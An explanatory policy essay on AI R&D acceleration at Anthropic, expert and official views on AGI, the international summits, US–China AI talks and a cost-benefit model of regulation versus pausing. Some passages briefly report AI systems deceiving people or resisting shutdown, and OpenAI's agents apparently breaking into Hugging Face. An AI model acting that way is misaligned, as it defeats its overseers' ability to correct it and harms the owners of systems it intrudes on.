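Narayanan says self-improving AI could break his framework, so evidence about it matters more to his case than another benchmark record. When Anthropic published its figure of 26% for research done with only high-level supervision, he replied that handing tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress, and that faster progress is not an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's chart put the next level of autonomy at 0%. Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck because they will have to do the essential work that can't be specified as a task.

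According to the economics blog's essay, the writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI could automate only short stretches of research and that overall progress showed no acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas thought that progress had accelerated but that each further gain cost more than the last.

On 5 November, METR published the most detailed evidence so far. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and they guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.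 If so, scores would be rising only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details would help others go faster, and said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

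Employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Even if the employees are right, their twelvefold gain has only about doubled the company's rate of progress, so something else is holding research back.

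Readers drew opposite conclusions from the report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks the models may have crossed its early-warning threshold.

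*Iron Makes Iron* distinguishes weak recursion, in which people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which the technology designs its own successor. Smiths using iron tools to make iron and engineers using software to write software are both examples of weak recursion. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. It also suggests that METR's explanation overlooks the computing power companies use to run their models, which has grown enormously.

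The METR report weakens Naam's claim that progress has not accelerated, but it can't settle the matter. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the trend had not changed, apart from one jump in 2026. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, and few people outside the companies can see those. The evidence still favours Narayanan on his main point, because people continue to direct the research. But METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

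### Which claims each group denies

The table applies the five claims that people tend to bundle together. A dash means that the group has taken no clear position.

| | AGI is possible | It may come within 10–20 years | Very large effects | Catastrophic risk | New rules now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | In the long run | No | Yes, over decades | Some kinds | Yes, but not drastic ones |
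| LeCun | Yes | Not through language models | Yes | Not extinction | Not on research |
| Marcus | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Some kinds | Yes |
| Bender and Gebru | Not from present systems | No | Mainly harmful ones | Not extinction | Yes, on present harms |
| Acemoglu | – | Doubtful | Not within ten years | – | Yes, on jobs and inequality |
| Sacks and Krishnan, August 2025 | – | Not imminent | Yes | Doubtful | Few |

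These groups mainly share doubts about timing, at least for current methods. Several still want new rules, so lawmakers cannot assume that an expert who dismisses imminent AGI opposes regulation. Narayanan, Kapoor, LeCun and Marcus belong to the supposed consensus if it is that AI will have very large effects, but not if it is that AI may soon cause human extinction.

### What both sides could sign

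Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. That July, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. In November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which they drafted with Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher.

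Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the three *AI 2027* forecasters that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides also agreed that if such systems arrived and spread within ten years, the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. The forecasters gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, later than their April estimates.

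Both sides thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. But Narayanan and Kapoor think a high score is weak evidence that AI can do the job, while *AI 2027* treats some tests of research skill as important evidence that AI research will soon be automated.

Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction already looks doubtful. If the mathematical results of 2026 hold up, AI has come close to doing this in at least one field, and both sides were too cautious.

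They also agreed that governments should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, and that independent auditors should examine models during and after training. Both sides wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and both opposed letting current AI control critical systems on its own. They all thought that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, though they disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

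*AI 2027* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what would keep people safe if strong AGI arrived. *AI 2027* expects other controls to fail as AI becomes more and more superhuman, so it considers giving such systems the right goals essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help to manage its effects. But in September 2026 Narayanan wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement could break the balance between people and machines, and that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

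## What policymakers believe and what governments have said

Politicians and officials have answered far fewer survey questions about AI than AI researchers have. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which focused on uses such as self-driving cars and automated surgery. For national politicians, most of the evidence comes from small polls, a lobbying campaign and the texts that governments sign, and it is much weaker than the evidence about researchers.

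### Local officials in the United States

The survey by Hatz and colleagues is the most careful of these sources. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls elected officials, drew random samples of officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 officials completed the survey. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, 504 officials answered the same questions.

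| Share agreeing that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16 in a year. CivicPulse drew a new sample each time, so part of the rise could come from differences in who answered. But a change in the party mix cannot explain the rise, because the 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans than the first sample.

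Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. The share expecting it to be positive fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share expecting it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

The survey also covered specific effects between 2025 and 2050. In the two survey years combined, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 56% thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely, while 62% expected it to help American innovation. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most of these questions but differed more about what to do. Democrats were more likely to want rules for AI in hiring and in the courts, regulation to make AI systems safe and fair, stronger antitrust law, and help for people who lose work or wages.

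Officials in the survey who expected much the same effects from AI still divided by party over policy, presumably because they already disagreed about how much the government should do. This suggests that a consensus about AI would not necessarily produce a consensus about rules. Even so, large majorities of the whole sample favoured stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers (76%) and regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%).

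The survey did not cover transformative AI. Its seventeen questions on effects did not mention AGI or human extinction, and none of its fifteen policies involved licensing the most powerful models or pausing their development. To keep the survey short, each official saw only five of the policies, so about a third of the sample judged each one.

The respondents were also local officials, not national legislators. More than half thought their own government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel well enough informed to make them. Local officials' views can still matter at higher levels of government, and Hatz and colleagues mention that guidelines from the city of Seattle influenced state law in Washington. The answers show how quickly politicians' opinions moved after one product launch, but they date from the middle of 2023 and don't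 show what those politicians think now.

### Members of Parliament and of Congress

YouGov polled 108 British MPs online in May 2023. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The sample matched the make-up of the House of Commons at the time, with a margin of error of about nine points. A bigger problem is that the survey predates the general election of July 2024, which replaced about half of the House. The question about optimism also did not measure how large an effect MPs expected, since an MP who saw AI as a handy office tool and one who thought it would cure most diseases could both have called themselves optimistic.

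More recent evidence comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Between September 2024 and February 2026, it gave 140 introductory briefings to members and staff of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and asked politicians to support a public statement. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 politicians had done so by February 2026. The total reached 125 in May.

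The supporters endorsed a claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the Labour Party had promised before it won the 2024 election. They committed themselves to more on regulation than the signatories of the 22-word sentence of 2023 did, but to less on extinction, since their statement only reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority. Their statement does not mention a ban, although ControlAI now argues for one.

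When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and their staff, they predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The campaign's clearest result is that some legislators were willing to. But its 125 supporters make up only about 7% of the members of these legislatures, and the total does not include anyone who listened and declined.

The way the campaign grew also makes the signatures hard to interpret. The first ten supporters took the most work to recruit. Once there were forty or fifty, they began introducing their colleagues to the campaign, and more and more voters used ControlAI's online tool to write to their MPs. A politician who signed late may have found the argument convincing, trusted a colleague, or wanted to satisfy constituents.

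García Martínez reports that many parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives people or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. She also quotes an American campaigner who met a member of Congress in 2025 who did not know that people cannot simply inspect a language model to see how it works. Another congressional office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. These anecdotes come from people who argue that AI policy needs more campaigners, and who therefore have a reason to stress the ignorance they found. Still, the anecdotes fit the YouGov poll, in which MPs admitted that they did not understand the subject.

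The broadest evidence on the US Congress comes from *What Washington Says About AGI*, a do-it-yourself study posted online. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's public statements about AI. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how much they thought about competition with China.

Only about 20 of the 535 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously. The 21 named are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and one independent, Bernie Sanders. Seven of them, including six of the Republicans, worried only or mainly about losing a race to China. Those who worried most about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats, and most of the ten Democrats wanted to make AGI safer.

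The author admits that the scores are noisy, though they looked reasonable in spot checks. The method also depends on what members have said in public, and the search found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 of them, some of whom may have strong private opinions. A reader who works in politics warned in a comment that a member can also express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that would address it.

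A list like this goes out of date quickly. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman not on the list, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

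### Security officials

People who work on national security seem to take transformative AI more seriously than the average legislator does. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included former under secretaries, retired generals, former senior directors of the National Security Council and many people still serving in government. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises the launch event at which the institute's staff described the results.

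Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI much later, in 2050, although the two surveys may have used very different definitions. Respondents were also very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Someone could agree with that while picturing software that runs for weeks without supervision, so it is not necessarily a prediction of disaster.

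The survey also asked whether respondents could accept the risk of losing control of AI and of a resulting catastrophe. Over half put the risk "at or above" the level they considered acceptable. Because that group includes people who find the risk just tolerable, the result does not establish that a majority thinks the risk is too high.

Respondents also largely agreed that AI makes biological weapons easier to develop. This surprised Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who hears much less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Security officials may know more about who wants such weapons, while laboratory scientists know more about how hard they are to make.

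The sample is small, and the institute deliberately looked for people who deal with AI; 93% had worked on AI policy. People who choose that work probably take AI more seriously than other officials do, so the results cannot be applied to the Pentagon or the State Department as a whole. But a president or committee chair is likely to consult these people, so their opinions matter more than one would expect from such a small group. They answered just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so the survey probably does not overstate how worried they are today.

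### The summits after Bletchley

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, 28 countries accepted that the most capable AI models might do catastrophic harm. Governments have not built steadily on that position at the three summits in the series since then.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples of such abilities included helping terrorists make biological weapons and evading human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not sign the agreement. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

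France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that had little to do with catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. US Vice President J. D. Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry.

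In February 2026, more than eighty countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that focused mainly on spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary measures. This time the United States, Britain and China all signed. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the texts dealt less and less with catastrophic risk. The hosts also invited more countries, so vaguer wording does not explain all of the growth. The additional signatures do not show that international agreement had become much stronger, because governments had mostly moved on to a subject that divided them less.

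The American position changed most, because of an election. The United States signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, but under President Trump it refused to sign in Paris and at New Delhi rejected global governance of AI. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, so new evidence about AI is unlikely to have caused the change.

The Trump administration objects to international AI agreements that might restrain American companies, but it welcomes ones that might strengthen them. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and the supply chains that AI depends on, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports.

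### Governments and the scientific reports

The first full edition of Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, which the Bletchley governments had agreed to support, came out in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Thirty countries (including China), the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated experts to advise on it.

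Nominating an expert commits a government to little. The report summarises research on AI's capabilities and risks and records where scientists disagree, but it recommends no policies, and a government can support it while rejecting any particular finding. Even so, according to Bengio, the United States backed the first edition but not the second.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create a separate scientific panel of 40 members to assess the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. The assembly approved the list of members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

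That vote shows that most governments want independent scientific advice about AI, or at least a say in who gives it. Many poorer countries have no AI laboratory or safety institute of their own, and a UN panel gives them access to expertise and some influence over the discussion. They could want both without expecting AGI.

### China and the talks with the United States

China's government has consistently said that AI needs international governance and that the United Nations should lead it. In July 2025 it also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the UN should be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

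In November President Xi Jinping also told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement includes a forecast or a probability. They show that keeping control of AI is official policy, but not whether Chinese leaders expect machines that would be hard to control. China also has an interest in the UN route whatever its leaders believe, because it has far more influence there than in a group of America's allies.

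The United States and China began formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration restarted the talks in September 2026 as part of its trade negotiations with China. China's commerce ministry called the September meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

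Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Both official announcements appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and apart from the name of the technology they are almost identical. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred word for AI. The Chinese government called them the AI dialogue. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, but China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

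In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to use the talks to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and he hoped to prevent misunderstandings. He also said that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

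Even an agreement as limited as the incident channel depends on domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Triolo suggests that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

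Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways, once as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and once as covering only "major" military operations. The narrower version would bar AI from launching a major operation on its own but still allow it to choose individual targets.

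VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision but may not really be making it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

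The two governments scheduled the dialogue's next round for 27 November, again within the trade talks, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, both trade negotiators, led the September round. This arrangement gives the dialogue powerful sponsors, but also means a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

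Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on now. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to accept limits. He still sees some value in the talks because they may help each government understand the risks and trust the other a little more.

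### What a public statement is worth

A politician's statement about AI is evidence of what that politician believes, but it is also an attempt to influence an audience, such as voters. A British MP whose constituents write in about superintelligence has a reason to sound worried, and a candidate in a district that hopes for a new data centre has a reason to sound enthusiastic.

Money can also keep politicians quiet. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were gathering up to $200 million to defeat candidates they considered unhelpful to AI development in the 2026 American midterm elections. She also cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many of them must have worked on other subjects. A member of Congress who privately fears AI might reasonably avoid the subject, and would then be among the 151 on whom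 the review found nothing substantial.

Governments that want investment tend to talk about opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of planned AI investment in France. A host seeking investment is unlikely to fill its summit declaration with warnings, whatever its scientific advisers think.

Leaders who want their country to win a race to develop AI have a reason to exaggerate how much winning matters. American politicians who say that AGI is close often add that China must not get it first, which supports spending on chips and power stations and weakens the case for slowing down. Some of them surely believe the forecast, but it is useful to them even if they don't, so it is weaker evidence than the same forecast from someone who would prefer it to be false.

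Actions with real downsides are better evidence than statements. The United States limits the chips that its companies may sell to China, which reduces their sales and risks retaliation. Bessent said in November that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy with a licence. A government would be unlikely to accept those downsides for a technology it considered minor. But export controls make sense both to an official who thinks of AI as a better weapon and to one who expects superintelligence, so they don't show which view the government holds.

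Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Taken literally, that ranks AI above electricity and close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. In the same speech, Trump said that the technology had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it.

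## Does agreeing that AI matters imply agreeing on rules?

Senator Graham could not see how Christina Montgomery of IBM could call AI transformative and still oppose a new regulator. Her two views are consistent, because it takes several further claims to get from "AI will have very large effects" to "governments should write new rules now". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. AI will have very large effects.
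2. Some of those effects will be serious harms that developers will not prevent unaided.
3. Governments can write rules that reduce the harms at an acceptable cost.
4. Writing those rules now is better than waiting.
5. Governments should therefore write them now.

The surveys of researchers say little about whether companies would prevent the harm, whether rules would work, or when to introduce them.

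A government can prepare for large effects from AI without being sure they will happen, and people who expect small effects, such as Acemoglu, may still want rules. Both points weaken the usual objection to the opening claim, which is that AI's effects will come too slowly to need special rules.

### Would developers prevent the harm themselves?

A company whose product injures people can lose customers and lawsuits, and much of what people fear from AI, such as fraud and breaking into computers, is already a crime. Many opponents of new rules conclude that existing law is enough.

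This works less well for very large risks, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $3 billion to remove a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. On average, the precaution would save society $10 billion but save the company's owners only about $1 billion, which is less than it costs. Owners care about more than money and might die in the disaster themselves, but they also face the pressure from less careful rivals that Hendrycks described.

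Existing law also mostly applies after harm has occurred. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to deal with every case, while the developer might have little or no duty to prevent more. Ball is a policy researcher who opposes a central AI regulator. He wants governments to keep enforcing existing law against people who misuse AI, but even he doesn't think this is enough for the most capable systems.

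### Can governments write rules that work?

Ball agrees with much of what supporters of regulation believe about AI. He expects it to soon match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, and he writes that researchers do not fully understand how to control it. His objections to a central regulator are mostly about government.

Ball worries that an agency with general power over AI could be captured by the companies it regulates. This can happen without corruption, because officials who know less than the companies find it hard not to defer to them. He worries even more about everyone else who would lobby the agency. AI threatens the incomes of media companies, lawyers, teachers and many other professionals, and the agency would give them all one place to go for protection. They might, for example, persuade it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes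 with their work. Ball thinks elected politicians should settle such conflicts openly.

Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a competent regulator. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls often won support from both parties, but he says the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly and used outdated computer systems.

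People can reasonably fear that rules would concentrate power, and also that AI would concentrate power without them. The paper on an intelligence explosion by Hinton, Bengio and others includes the second danger. The danger from rules also depends on the kind of rule, since a licensing agency can keep new companies out, while a duty to publish safety plans gives officials no such power.

On expertise, Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) accepts that regulators know less than developers, and therefore recommends that the law start mostly with broad principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. It would not prescribe a particular training technique, because regulators are probably better at judging a company's methods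 than at designing them. The rules would become more specific as knowledge improved.

This plan needs a strong regulator, though, because companies can interpret a broad principle to suit themselves unless somebody competent checks. Schuett and colleagues therefore want close oversight and an urgent effort to build expertise in government. An agency as underfunded as the one Ball describes could not provide that oversight.

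Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Because several bodies would compete, developers could choose the most lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against this.

*Both eyes open* (2023) models a similar system, a market of private regulators, mathematically. In the model, measures that deter more unsafe behaviour often cause more over-regulation, which means slowing companies down when the risks are low. Under uncertainty, the market balanced safety against over-regulation much better than a government that regulated companies directly. This result is suggestive at best, because it depends on quantities that the paper calls highly uncertain.

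### Act now or wait?

In 1980 the technology policy scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee the harm. Once the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars add that laws change more slowly than technology, which they call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that scholars now apply both ideas to AI, because many risks of generative AI became apparent only after its wide release.

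People who want to wait stress how little anyone knows at the start, and they can point to rules that became outdated. Several early schemes used a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, to identify the most advanced models. Companies then began to make "reasoning" models by giving existing language models a lot of extra training. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were among the most capable in the world. A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies, since smaller ones will eventually cross a line drawn for today's leaders. Ball would rather regulate the leading companies as a whole than particular models.

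But waiting can make a rule useless. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to a pandemic. Closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they know enough, closing it may no longer help, so the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. The same might happen with an AI system that spreads quickly and causes one failure after another. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas doctors have seen many epidemics.

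Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. A duty to report test results, for instance, gives officials some of the knowledge they lack and is fairly easy to repeal. An early rule need not be permanent. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months, though a law passed by Congress would be harder to undo.

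Whether to regulate early depends heavily on how fast the harm would come and whether anyone could reverse it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for governments to learn as they go. The paper on an intelligence explosion warns of dangers that arrive faster than society can adapt. Both sides think AI is very important, but they could reasonably disagree about when the same rule should take effect.

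### Why higher stakes may not settle the dispute

If a rule slows careful developers, a less careful developer in a rival country may build dangerous AI first. This is probably the hardest objection to answer by pointing to AI's importance, because someone who thinks AI matters enormously has more reason to fear that outcome.

A simple model shows why. Let *L* be the loss at stake and *p* its chance. A rule removes a share *r* of that risk and has a fixed cost *C*. It also adds a chance *q* of an equally large loss, because a less careful rival pulls ahead. Then:

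Net benefit = *L*(*pr* − *q*) − *C*

Suppose two officials agree that the chance of disaster is 10% and that a rule costing $2 billion would halve it. One thinks a rival would gain nothing from the rule, and the other thinks the rival's gain would add a 7% chance of disaster.

| Loss at stake | Net benefit if *q* = 0 | Net benefit if *q* = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +3 | −4 |
| 1,000 | +48 | −22 |

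With a loss of 100, the rule prevents an average loss of 5 and costs 2, so the first official calculates a net gain of 3. The second official subtracts another 7 and gets −4. If both then decide that ten times as much is at stake, the gap between their results grows from 7 to 70. They still agree about how important AI is, but they disagree much more about the rule.

Raising the stakes does lead some people to support the rule. The break-even value of *q* is 3% when the loss is 100 and 4.8% when the loss is 1,000, so someone who puts *q* at 4% will switch from opposing the rule to supporting it. But the break-even value stays below 5% however large the loss, so people who put *q* above 5% will oppose the rule more strongly the more they think AI matters.

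The extinction questions in the surveys of AI researchers measure *p* but not *r* or *q*. Without *r* and *q*, even a perfect consensus on the chance of extinction would not show whether a rule is worth having.

The value of *q* also depends on the rule. A licence that takes a year to obtain might help a rival a great deal, whereas publishing a safety plan takes a few employees a few weeks. Requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft could make *q* negative, because the weights would be harder for a rival to steal. The objection that regulation would help China is therefore much stronger against some rules than others, and people who raise it should specify which rules they mean.

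The model treats the cost of the rule as fixed, but a rule that delays useful AI costs more if AI is more useful. Higher stakes might therefore fail to persuade even people who object only to the cost. The model also counts a loss of 1,000 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 100, while many people would pay extra to avoid a loss from which nobody could recover. It compares one rule with doing nothing and ignores the chance to learn from a rule and then change it. It also adds up everybody's gains and losses, but a developer who bears most of the cost may oppose the rule even if the total is positive.

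### When high stakes point to a pause

Some people, including the signatories of the 2023 pause letter and the campaigners at ControlAI, conclude from the high stakes that ordinary rules are too weak, and want a pause or a ban.

In the same formula, suppose a pause would remove 90% of the risk, cost 20, and not help any rival. If the loss at stake is 100, the net benefit is −11 for the pause and +3 for the milder rule. If the loss is 1,000, the net benefit is +70 for the pause and +48 for the milder rule. A person who raises only their estimate of the loss can therefore move from supporting the milder rule to wanting a pause.

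A pause in one country would presumably help rivals more than a reporting duty would. If a one-country pause added a 12% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, the result would be −50. Supporters of a pause therefore have good reason to want one that binds every country with leading developers. Each government would then need a way to check that the others were complying.

People who are nearly certain of disaster reach a different conclusion. If Yudkowsky is right that superhuman AI would kill everyone, a rival can hardly add to the danger, because the chance of disaster is already close to 100%. But a pause in one country would remove very little of the risk, since someone else would build superhuman AI anyway, so he would still need other countries to join.

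A pause also delays any benefits of AI, which are likely to be larger if AI matters more. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases may think a great many people would die because of a year's delay. Supporters of a pause also argue from high stakes, so agreeing that the stakes are high is not enough to settle whether to pause.

### Atomic energy in 1946

Governments faced a similar problem with atomic energy. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, leaders didn't need to be persuaded that it was important. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on controlling it.

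That June, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous activities, such as producing fuel that could be used in bombs, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

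Within days the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first. It also refused to give up the veto. Each side had a plausible fear. The American plan would have made the Soviet Union accept inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet plan would have made the United States disarm before anyone could check whether others were secretly building bombs. At the end of the year the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

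Both governments agreed about the stakes and even about the need for some international control, but they disagreed about which of them would be vulnerable while the rules came into force, which is roughly what *q* stands for in the model. High stakes made that disagreement worse because each had more to lose if the other cheated.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that matter for regulation. Bombs need rare materials that inspectors can look for, while anyone who has an AI model's files can copy it. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the bomb. By 1946 people had also seen what the bomb did, so agreement about the danger was far stronger than it is for AI today.

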